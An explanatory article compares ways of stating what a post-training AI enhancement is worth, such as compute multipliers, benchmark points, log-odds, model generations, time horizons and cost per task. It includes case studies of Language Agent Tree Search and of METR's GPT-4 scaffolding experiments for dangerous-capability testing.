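# Ways to report what an AI enhancement is worth: benchmark points, model generations, time horizons and cost per task

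## What an enhancement is, and five ways to state its worth

An AI enhancement is any change that improves a language model's results after pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. A developer may train the model further on examples of good work. A customer with no access to the model's internals can still write a better prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or pay for several attempts at each problem and keep the best one. Such changes often improve results a lot and cost little compared with pretraining, so people who buy AI systems, forecast their progress or test them for dangerous abilities want to know what an enhancement is worth. Testers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's measured result and what it achieves with better prompting, tools or surrounding software.

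There is no agreed unit for the worth of an enhancement. Writers may report the same improvement as a factor of training compute, ten points on a benchmark, half the step to the next model, an increase in the length of task an agent can finish, or a change in the price of a finished task. These figures rest on different data, and one of them can improve while another gets worse.

### Five kinds of enhancement

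In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted enhancements into five kinds. Their examples still show the range of enhancements, although the agents of 2026 are far more elaborate than the ones they surveyed.

Prompting is the simplest enhancement. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, and the model writes its own steps before answering. This requires no retraining, but the model may produce ten times as much text per question.

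WebGPT is an example of tool use. OpenAI recorded people answering questions with a web browser, then trained GPT-3 further on the recordings. This extra training used about 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

A scaffold, often called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it acts or stops. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, rank them, store them in memory and work through them in a loop. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, describes a simpler scaffold called ReAct, in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Scaffolds can also be much larger. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list memory management, written skill guides, calls to other models and rounds of self-critique among the things that current scaffolds handle.

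Solution selection means generating several answers and choosing one. In a well-known case, a model writes 100 solutions to a maths problem, and a second copy of that model, fine-tuned to predict whether a solution is correct, picks the one to submit.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data. Google made Minerva, for example, by training its language model PaLM further on scientific papers with the equations deliberately left in. This took roughly 10% of the compute used for pretraining, which is a lot compared with other enhancements in the survey.

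The kinds of enhancement overlap (WebGPT involves both tool use and fine-tuning), and their costs arise at different times. Minerva's extra training is a one-time expense, while choosing among 100 solutions multiplies the cost of every question by about 200.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit because gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. They asked how a ten-point gain in accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, compares with a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test, since one may require a far larger increase in ability than the other. Some benchmarks don't report accuracy at all. Training compute seemed a good common unit because research on scaling laws had tied it closely to general capability.

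Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p′ of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p′ without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhanced model performs like a plain model with five times the training compute.

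The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a new model just to find C′. One shortcut is to look for a larger plain model that the smaller enhanced model beats. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PaLM with 62 billion parameters and chain-of-thought prompting outscored PaLM with 540 billion parameters and ordinary prompting. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 9 times as much training compute. The other route is to fit a curve, P = f(C), to plain models of several sizes and read off the compute at which it reaches p′. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is R^(g/G), where multiplying compute by R adds G points and the enhancement adds g points. Davidson and colleagues used this formula for a verifier trained with feedback on each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The change added 8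 points, while 200 times as much compute added 20, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Either route calls for a family of comparable models whose training compute is known. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes in its newsletter that outsiders often do not know the training compute of commercial models, and that public figures for post-training compute are even scarcer. The models should also have been trained on an amount of data suited to their size. The largest PaLM model had too little data for its size, which made scaling up look less effective than it should have and the enhancement look more effective. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with better-trained models and a different set of tasks, most estimates fell to between 1.2 and 2.

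A multiplier also applies only at a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so a single multiplier is the value of that function at one stated amount of compute. Epoch AI quotes a comparison from that work in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needs 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. When the gain varies with scale, the multiplier also depends on whether one asks how much more compute the plain model would need or how much compute the enhanced model could do without.

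The compute-equivalent gain is undefined for some enhancements. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web however long it trains, so no C′ exists for tasks that require those things. The multiplier also leaves out running cost, so Davidson and colleagues list the one-time cost and the cost per use in separate columns.

### An invented example

The other four measures are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose an agent completes 40% of the tasks in a benchmark. An enhancement raises this to 50% and increases the average cost of an attempt from $1.00 to $1.60. The developer's next model scores 60% without the enhancement. Experiments with smaller and larger versions of the original model show that ten times the training compute adds 20 percentage points.

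The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. This treats the 20 points as exact and assumes that scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, so that a 10-point gain requires √10 times as much compute. The result is sensitive to the 20-point figure. If tenfold compute added only 10 points, the same enhancement would be worth a factor of 10; if it added 30, the factor would be about 2.2. A high multiplier can therefore come from a benchmark on which extra training adds few points, a problem that Davidson and colleagues also point out.

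### Benchmark points and log-odds

The percentage-point gain is p′ − p, here 10 points. Calculating it requires no other model and no information about any training run, and a reader can check it against two published scores. However, it means little outside the benchmark and the conditions of the test. One of those conditions is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger budgets bring substantial gains that vary sharply between benchmarks. If the enhanced agent had a larger budget than the baseline, the extra budget may account for some of the 10 points.

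Points also have a problem at the ends of the scale. An agent that scores 94%, for example, can gain only six more. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in ability than a one-point step near the middle, so they plot scores in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p, also called its logit, is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gain in log-odds is logit p′ − logit p. This gain is 0.19 from 94% to 95% and 0.04 from 50% to 51%, so the first step counts almost five times as much. In the invented example, the log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0, a gain of 0.41.

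The stretching is probably right if the last few tasks are the hardest ones, but if they have a faulty answer key, log-odds magnify an error. The scale also can't be used at exactly 0% or 100%, where the logarithm is infinite, and it doesn't account for guessing, which scores 25% on average on a test with four options per question.

### Model generations

A reader who has used two successive models has some feel for the difference between them, and the model-generation equivalent borrows that feel. It divides the enhancement's gain by the gain from switching to a named successor:

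(p′ − p) / (q − p)

where q is the successor's score. In the example this is 10/20, or half a generation. METR (2024) made an early comparison of this sort, finding that OpenAI's post-training had added about as much to GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

The ratio depends as much on its denominator, the gap between the two models' scores, as on the enhancement. Both models need to be tested on the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget, and with similar effort put into getting good results from each. METR's researchers had tuned their agents mostly for GPT-4, and they warned that equal work on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap. A narrower gap would have made post-training worth more "GPTs". When the two models score nearly the same, the ratio becomes very large and unstable, and if the successor does worse on the benchmark, it turns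 negative.

An enhancement's worth in generations also depends on whether one measures gains in points or in log-odds. Both give one half in the example only because 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%. If the baseline scores 80% on a benchmark, the enhanced agent 90% and the successor 95%, the enhancement is worth two thirds of a generation in points and about 0.52 in log-odds. A capability index, a single score per model fitted to results on many benchmarks, can replace the individual benchmark score and make the unit less dependent on one set of tasks.

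In the invented numbers, the successor and tenfold compute each add 20 points, so "half a generation" and "3.2 times the compute" describe the same gain. Real successors have new data, architecture and post-training as well as more compute, so no fixed rate converts one figure into the other.

### Time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring an agent by the length of task it can finish. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, which take people from a second or so up to 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated times for the rest. They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve that relates success to task length:

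logit P = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. The time horizon h and the slope b are fitted to the data. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. At b = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on 23% of tasks four times as long.

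That value of b is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. By the formula, this puts b between 0.54 and 0.69.

The value of an enhancement is the time-horizon multiplier, h′/h. When an enhancement leaves b alone, subtracting one curve from the other gives

h′/h = 2^((logit p′ − logit p) / b)

for tasks of any one length. In the example the exponent is 0.41/0.6, or about 0.68, and the multiplier is 1.6. If every task in the benchmark takes a skilled person an hour, the enhancement has moved the horizon from about 38 minutes to 60.

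That figure depends on several assumptions. The first is the value of the slope. A slope of 0.54 would give a multiplier of 1.7, and 0.69 would give 1.5. The second is that the enhancement leaves the slope unchanged. Kwa and colleagues fit a separate slope, b, for each agent, and an enhancement could well change it, for instance by making an agent more reliable on short tasks without helping it complete longer ones. A change in slope doesn't affect this example only because the enhanced agent scores exactly 50%, which puts its horizon at one hour whatever its slope. The assumption that all tasks have the same length affects the result more. If half of them took 15 minutes and half took four hours, success on each half would respond less to a given shift in the horizon, and a rise from 40% to 50% overall would imply a multiplier of about 1.9. Converting a benchmark score into a horizon therefore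 requires knowing how long the tasks take.

A time horizon in minutes depends heavily on which people were timed doing the tasks. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A multiplier, which divides one horizon by another, is safer because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor cancels out.

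### Cost per completed task

Cost per completed task, unlike the earlier figures, includes the extra 60 cents per attempt. It is the total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. With an average cost c per attempt and a success rate p, this is c/p. The baseline costs $1.00/0.40 = $2.50 per completed task and the enhanced agent costs $1.60/0.50 = $3.20, so the enhancement makes a completed task 28% more expensive.

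An enhancement lowers c/p only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than the cost. Here success rose by a factor of 1.25, so any cost above $1.25 per attempt would have raised c/p. This condition is hard to meet for methods that improve accuracy by repeating attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) tested majority voting, in which a model answers several times and submits the most common answer, and found no economic gain on any of six datasets. Three votes triple the cost, but a model that is already right more than a third of the time cannot triple its success rate.

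Erol and colleagues define their version of the measure for one problem at a time. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, the expected price of a correct solution is c/p. Over a whole benchmark the same ratio is only an average, and it can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an agent solves one task 80% of the time and another never. Its overall success rate is 40%, so at $1.00 an attempt its cost per completed task is $2.50, but the expected price of a correct solution is $1.25 for the first task and infinite for the second. An enhancement that lets the agent solve a task it never could before may be worth buying even if it raises the average.

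The figure of 28% also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Erol and colleagues omit this cost from their basic formula but show how to add it. If a reviewer costs $2.00 per attempt, each success costs $3.00/0.40, or $7.50, with the baseline and $3.60/0.50, or $7.20, with the enhanced agent. The enhancement saves money whenever checking costs more than $1.40 per attempt. Failures can cost money too. Over 100 tasks, the enhancement costs an extra $60 and completes ten more, which is $6 for each additional success. A firm that hands failed tasks to an employee at $20 apiece should take the enhancement, even if its average cost per success is higher.

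At the other extreme, c/p can make a useless system look good. Erol and colleagues had a small model pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a quarter of random answers are right. By their measure, this cost about $0.0002 per problem, compared with $8.07 for the best real model. The $8.07 includes paying a human expert where the model was not worth using.

One-time costs must be counted separately because c covers only the cost of running the system. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) paid once to search for shorter prompts that worked equally well, and the savings covered that cost after 1,350 tasks. METR (2026) later proposed another measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress.

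### The Pareto frontier

A buyer who doesn't want accuracy and cost combined into one ratio can plot every system by both and look for the Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and strictly better on one of the two. In the example, the baseline is cheaper and the enhanced agent is more accurate, so if those are the only choices, both are on the frontier.

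The next model could push the enhanced agent off the frontier. At $1.50 per attempt, it would do so by being both cheaper and better. At $2.00, it could still do so in combination with the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier as a convex curve because a buyer can always split tasks at random between two systems. Sending half the tasks to the baseline and half to the $2.00 model gives 50% accuracy at an average of $1.50, which beats the enhanced agent at $1.60 even though neither system does so alone.

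Kapoor and colleagues recommend such plots because it is too easy to raise accuracy by spending more money. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they compared elaborate published agents with a simple strategy of retrying when the code failed its tests and gradually increasing the model's randomness. They found no significant difference in accuracy between that strategy and the best agent.

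The choice of cost axis can also change which models are on the frontier. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when the axis was tokens, but for only one when it was dollars. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends dollars for someone deciding what to buy, and compute or model size for a researcher who wants results that don't change with prices.

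### The example in one table

| Measure | Formula | Result | Needed besides p and p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | C′/C | 3.2 times | Effect of training compute on the same benchmark |
| Percentage-point gain | p′ − p | 10 points | Nothing |
| Log-odds gain | logit p′ − logit p | 0.41 | Nothing |
| Model-generation equivalent | (p′ − p)/(q − p) | 0.5 | Score q of a named successor |
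| Time-horizon multiplier | h′/h | 1.6 times | Human times for the tasks, and the slope b |
| Cost per completed task | c/p | $2.50 to $3.20 | Average cost per attempt, before and after |

Every row is calculated from the same two success rates, so their sampling error affects all the rows. If each agent attempts each of 200 benchmark tasks once, and the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gain runs from about 0.3 to 19.7 points. That is equivalent to between almost zero and almost one model generation. The compute-equivalent gain could be anywhere from 1.03 to 9.7, even if tenfold compute adds exactly 20 points. Repeating the attempts and comparing the agents task by task would usually narrow the range.

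## Language Agent Tree Search: compute multiplier against running cost

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that has a language model write many attempts at a problem, test them and build on the most promising ones. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and reported a record score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at above 10. Within a year, Kapoor and colleagues reran LATS alongside some very simple alternatives and measured the cost in dollars. On GPT-4, LATS cost about 70 times as much as the plain model and scored no better.

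All of this work used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the numbers are too. But any scaffold that is expensive to run can produce the same disagreement.

### How the search works

LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each node in the tree holds the problem, the steps the model has taken so far and the results that came back. In web shopping, for example, a step is a search or a click. On HumanEval, where each of the 164 problems asks for a Python function that matches a written description, every step is a complete program. The search then runs as follows:

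1. The model writes four tests of its own for the function.
2. The scaffold picks a node to build on.
3. The model writes five new solutions from that node.
4. The scaffold runs each solution against the tests and records the share it passes.
5. The scaffold uses these results to update the values of the earlier nodes on the same branch.
6. If a solution fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the failed attempt and the reflection to later prompts.

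After at most eight rounds, LATS submits the solution with the highest value, and the benchmark's real tests decide whether it is correct.

In the second step, the scaffold starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the branch with the highest value of

V + w √(ln Nₚ / N)

where V is the branch's average result so far, N is the number of visits to it, Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent and w is a weight. The first term steers the search towards attempts that have done well, and the second towards attempts it has rarely tried.

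Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 63% with the full method, 58% without reflection, and 37% without the model's own scoring of unfinished attempts.

### Where "above 10" came from

In the revised version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 solved 46.9% of HumanEval with chain-of-thought prompting, 56.9% with ReAct and 83.8% with LATS. LATS therefore gained 36.9 points over chain-of-thought prompting and 26.9 over ReAct. It raised GPT-4's score by 12.6 points, from 80.1% to 92.7%.

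Davidson and colleagues based their multiplier on HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt containing a few examples (83.8% against 80.1% in the revised figures). The exact training compute of the two models was not public, so they used common estimates of about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. This tenfold difference led them to put the gain "above 10". HumanEval was one of the few benchmarks where comparing an agent with a bare model made sense, because a bare model can write a short function without running it.

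The bound of 10 gives little information about LATS itself, because any enhancement that lifted GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 would have received the same bound, whether it scored just above GPT-4 or reached 99%. It is in effect a comparison in model generations with an estimated compute ratio attached. Counting from the chain-of-thought score, LATS was worth about 1.1 steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Davidson and colleagues also estimated a multiplier of about 400 for HotPotQA. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 15 points there, while LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, which gives 10^(39/15). They called the estimate very uncertain because it rests on a line through two data points. It is also doubtful because Zhou and colleagues' setup told the agent whether each answer was right and let LATS try up to 50 times. A user with a real question has no such signal, and neither does a larger model answering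 once.

The running cost was also an estimate. Davidson and colleagues multiplied eight rounds by five solutions per round by two model calls per solution, one to write it and one to reflect on it, and got 80 times the cost of asking the model once. This assumes that all calls are equally long and that the search uses its whole budget.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LATS costs more to run than simpler methods such as ReAct, but they compared its token use only with that of other tree searches. On HotPotQA, LATS used about 173,000 tokens per success, against 177,000 and 210,000 for two other tree searches. These figures suggest that LATS is economical for a tree search, but a buyer would also want to know what a single call to a better model costs.

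### The re-run with costs

Kapoor and colleagues supplied that comparison in 2024. They ran LATS and two other published agents on all 164 HumanEval problems. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LDB uses a model to debug code by following it as it runs. Against these they set the plain models and three strategies that take a few lines of code:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times in all, if its program fails the example tests in the problem description.
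- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and after each failure moves to a more expensive one, ending with GPT-4.

They ran every system five times. The table gives each system's average accuracy and total cost at April 2024 prices, and the cost per solved problem calculated from those two figures.

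| System | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 | 0.04 cents |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 0.2 cents |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 | 0.5 cents |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | 1.3 cents |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 | 1.5 cents |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 | 1.6 cents |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 | 1.7 cents |
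| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 | 2.7 cents |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 88.9% | $4.19 | 2.9 cents |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 | 4.2 cents |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs) | 92.9% | $7.26 | 4.8 cents |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% | $9.49 | 7.2 cents |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 | 93 cents |

Neither version of LATS was close to the Pareto frontier. Warming cost about a fiftieth as much as LATS on GPT-4, and its worst run (92.1%) beat the best LATS run (91.5%). Escalation cost about a thirty-fifth as much as LATS on GPT-3.5, and its worst run also beat the best LATS run on that model.

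The comparison behind "above 10" also failed. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 80.4%, below the 89.6% of plain GPT-4, and cost nearly five times as much. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of both models, which are closer to the ones Davidson and colleagues had in mind. LATS raised that version of GPT-3.5 from 75.2% to 77.4%, while plain GPT-4 scored 86.5%. If the two models still differ by a factor of 10 in training compute and scores rise linearly with its logarithm, the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(2.2/11.3), or about 1.6. Both versions of GPT-4 scored lower with LATS than without it, so there was no gain to convert into a compute multiplier.

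The gain from LATS on GPT-3.5 shrank from 36.9 points in the first paper to 6.5 in the re-run with newer models, mostly because the baseline was stronger. GPT-3.5 without LATS scored 27 points higher in the re-run, while the score with LATS was only 3.4 points lower. Newer models can't fully explain the stronger baseline, since the June 2023 version did just as well. The prompt in the re-run included the example tests, which may have helped. A reader who saw only the scores with LATS would have thought the two papers roughly agreed.

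The re-run was not perfectly fair to LATS. After corresponding with its developers, Kapoor and colleagues set it to write three solutions at a time instead of five. The same reduction had lowered the LATS score on HotPotQA from 63% to 58%, so a wider search might have done somewhat better here. The retry strategies could also check their programs against each problem's example tests, while LATS relied on tests written by the model, some of which may have been wrong. However, Kapoor and colleagues found that the original LATS code marked some incorrect solutions as correct. With the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one problem was still running after five hours, and they counted it as a failure.

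The measured costs also differ from the estimate of 80. LATS cost about 70 times as much as a single call on GPT-4 and roughly 190 times as much on GPT-3.5. With three solutions per round, the formula that gave 80 would have given 48. The formula counts calls but ignores their length, and LATS prompts get longer as failed attempts and reflections pile up. This probably explains much of the difference.

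Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection help with code generation, because developers of complex agents had not compared their agents with baselines as simple as these. They wrote that such techniques might help on harder programming tasks. HumanEval was a poor test of this because plain GPT-4 already solved nine problems in ten, and the example tests were inexpensive to run and gave a fairly reliable signal of when to try again.

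### Ranking the survey's entries by multiplier and by cost

The survey by Davidson and colleagues lists a multiplier and a running cost for most of its enhancements. For these four, sorting by one column gives exactly the reverse of sorting by the other:

| Enhancement | Multiplier | Inference cost | Benchmark | Plain system used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 | 200 times | School maths (GSM8K) | Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned on the same problems |
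| LATS | above 10 | about 80 times | HumanEval | GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt |
| Chain of thought | above 9 | 10 times | School maths (GSM8K) | Larger PaLM, ordinary prompt |
| Process-based feedback: the verifier learns from each step | about 8 | no added cost | Competition maths (MATH) | Verifier trained on final answers only |

Ranking the enhancements by multiplier puts verification first and process-based feedback last, while ranking them by low running cost swaps the two. Across the survey, Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements with higher multipliers also tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or at run time.

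Neither ranking is reliable, because the rows use different benchmarks and baselines. Process-based feedback appears to add no running cost only because its baseline already generates many solutions and uses a verifier to choose among them. Someone starting from a single answer would have to add the running cost of both steps.

The order by multiplier is also less certain than it looks, because three of the four figures are lower bounds, so a gain "above 9" could be larger than one "above 26". The bounds depend heavily on which models existed. The figure of 26, for example, is the estimated compute ratio between two sizes of GPT-3. The gain from chain of thought shrank when Davidson and colleagues used better-trained models, and the gain from LATS shrank in the re-run.

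Some enhancements can't be ranked by multiplier, but that doesn't mean they are weak. Parsel, a scaffold for programming, has a model split a task into small functions, write several versions of each and search for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5% of APPS, a harder programming benchmark. The previous best was 14.5%, so Parsel gained 11 points, or solved about 75% more problems. Davidson and colleagues wrote "not enough data" in the multiplier column because they had no suitable set of plain models to compare Parsel with.

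### Objections to the multiplier

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to build on the survey's numbers. Working with SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, they wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model might become as people invent new enhancements for it. For that they needed a single multiplier for the combined effect of all enhancements on an "average task". They published the work unfinished and said its serious limitations included the multiplier itself, many poorly informed guesses and the "ill-defined" average task.

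The trouble is easiest to see in the estimates for the average task. Lifland and colleagues treated five types of benchmark as important: question answering, common-sense reasoning, maths, coding and mixed collections. As a rough rule, an enhancement that helped with only one type got a fifth of its measured gain. They reduced the figure for WebGPT, the browsing model, from 20 on question answering to 8 on average, as if it helped with two of the five. For LATS they estimated about 20 on HumanEval, using an S-shaped curve, and about 400 on HotPotQA, then kept the lower figure. They described the adjustments as ad hoc, and another equally sensible rule could have produced a very different number.

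Combining the enhancements required another guess, about how much they overlap. Before LATS, the running total for scaffolds was 7. Lifland and colleagues raised this to the power 0.4 to allow for overlap, then multiplied by 20 to get 44. An exponent of 0.1, which they used for Reflexion, would have given 24, and assuming no overlap would have given 140.

The paper defines an enhancement as something that raises inference cost by no more than 100 times, but it includes two that exceed this limit, LATS at about 160 times and verification at 200. It acknowledges that the limit is arbitrary and that the right one depends on the use.

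Lifland and colleagues' other objection is that researchers tend to present a method on the tasks and settings where it does best, so published results overstate its typical value. They wanted new experiments, preferably on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, instead of a multiplier for an imaginary task. They also suggested that the progress of actual models might be a more intuitive yardstick than training compute alone.

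Davidson and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with everything, while many enhancements help only with certain tasks. For Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, their estimates range from no gain in translation to above 20 in maths. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure, but argued that the estimates are informative in aggregate.

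That defence works against random errors, which tend to cancel out over many estimates, but less well against selection, which pushes most estimates upwards. Davidson and colleagues listed this bias among their caveats, and their method added to it because they normally kept the comparison with the highest multiplier when a benchmark allowed several. The survey supports the claim that cheap changes after training can matter a great deal on particular tasks, but it can't support a total for all enhancements. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient for such a total.

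The multiplier's omission of running cost matters less for some purposes than others. Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of a single use is usually trivial to someone who only wants to show that a model can do something. Even LATS on GPT-4 cost 82 cents per attempted problem, which would not deter a safety tester or a thief. For them, the more important result of the re-run is that LATS did not raise the score.

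### Later agent evaluations

Later evaluations made cost a standard part of the result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, records accuracy and dollar cost for every run. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, plots the scores of 23 agents against their average cost per task and finds eight on the Pareto frontier. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, which leaves far more room for improvement than HumanEval did.

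More expensive agents generally did better on *SLR-Eval*, although more reasoning effort did not help every model. Because cost appears next to the score, a buyer can see how much the last few points cost. Opus 5.5 at a lower effort setting reached 61% of the top score for $0.47 per task, a tenth of the price.

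## GPT-4's post-training and METR's scaffolds, measured in model generations

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that compared the gains from enhancing a model with the gain from switching to the next one. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work on prompts, tools and scaffolding added another 8 points.

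METR wanted these numbers for safety testing. Testers looking for dangerous abilities can see only what a model does with the enhancements available at the time. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, or a thief may improve a stolen copy. METR (2024) therefore suggested allowing for later improvements in an example protocol for such tests, and the experiment gave a first rough idea of how large those improvements might be.

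### The tasks, models and scaffolds

METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families. Four families covered question answering and reasoning: 50 science questions from GPQA, which the agent could research online; 49 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants; 38 rough numerical estimates without internet access; and 14 puzzles in which the agent had to find an input that maximised an unknown function. Most of the other 44 tasks involved programming or system administration, such as repairing a broken server or building a simple web service.

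METR ran each task three times if its family had fewer than ten tasks, for a total of 249 runs per agent. Even so, the four question-and-reasoning families accounted for 61% of the weight, and METR acknowledged that tasks of this kind had too much weight.

The agents used four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- Basic has a short prompt and two tools, which run Bash commands and Python code. The model writes its actions as plain text.
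- Chat uses OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- All tools adds file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, along with adjusted prompts.
- All tools + RM has the model write eight possible actions at every step. A reward model (RM), which METR made by fine-tuning the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picks one of them.

METR ran the basic scaffold with three versions of GPT-4: the raw pretrained model, the first public release of March 2023 and the June 2023 update. The raw model's prompt also included a worked example of agent behaviour. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different pretrained base, so METR could not have attributed a difference in scores to post-training alone.

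Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that limit. The large budget probably helped the most elaborate scaffold, since its reward model roughly doubled the tokens used per step.

| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Basic | 5 ± 2% |
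| June 2023 | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 | All tools + RM | 38 ± 6% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by resampling the tasks. The first gain is 25 points when calculated from the rounded rates, but METR reports 26, presumably because it used unrounded figures.

The second gain was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the interval for the 8-point gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its model has been competently fine-tuned for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. In its 2026 tests, METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its default scaffolds, which is consistent with dramatic improvements being hard to achieve.

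The 8-point gain also depends on the baseline. METR tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR's best scaffold would have shown a larger gain over either of them. METR did not test LATS because it needs feedback on repeated submissions, which METR's tasks did not allow.

### Eight points as a share of 26

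OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points and METR's own improvements added 8, or about 0.31 times as much. In log-odds, post-training added 2.10 and METR's improvements added 0.36, or about 0.17 times as much.

The reason is easier to see in odds. At a success rate of 5%, an agent succeeds once for every 19 failures. At 30% it succeeds about 8 times for every 19 failures, and at 38% about 12 times. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds of success by 8, and METR's work multiplied them by 1.4. Points measure how many more tasks the agent completes, while log-odds measure the factor by which its odds grew, so the same gain in points is much larger in log-odds when it starts near zero.

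In its protocol, METR agrees that a rise from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%, which favours something like log-odds. But an agent that has to complete dozens of routine tasks in a row will almost never finish if it succeeds at each one only 10% of the time. For that kind of work, the early gains are worth less than they would be on a log-odds scale.

The share is also more sensitive to the starting score in log-odds than in points. If the raw model's true success rate were 3% instead of 5%, the share in log-odds would be 0.14, and at 7% it would be 0.21. In points, the same change moves the share only from 0.30 to 0.35. A score of 5% is also very low for these tasks. If METR kept the four answer options on the GPQA questions, an agent that guessed on those and failed everything else would also have scored about 5%. The raw model may often have failed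 to submit a usable answer.

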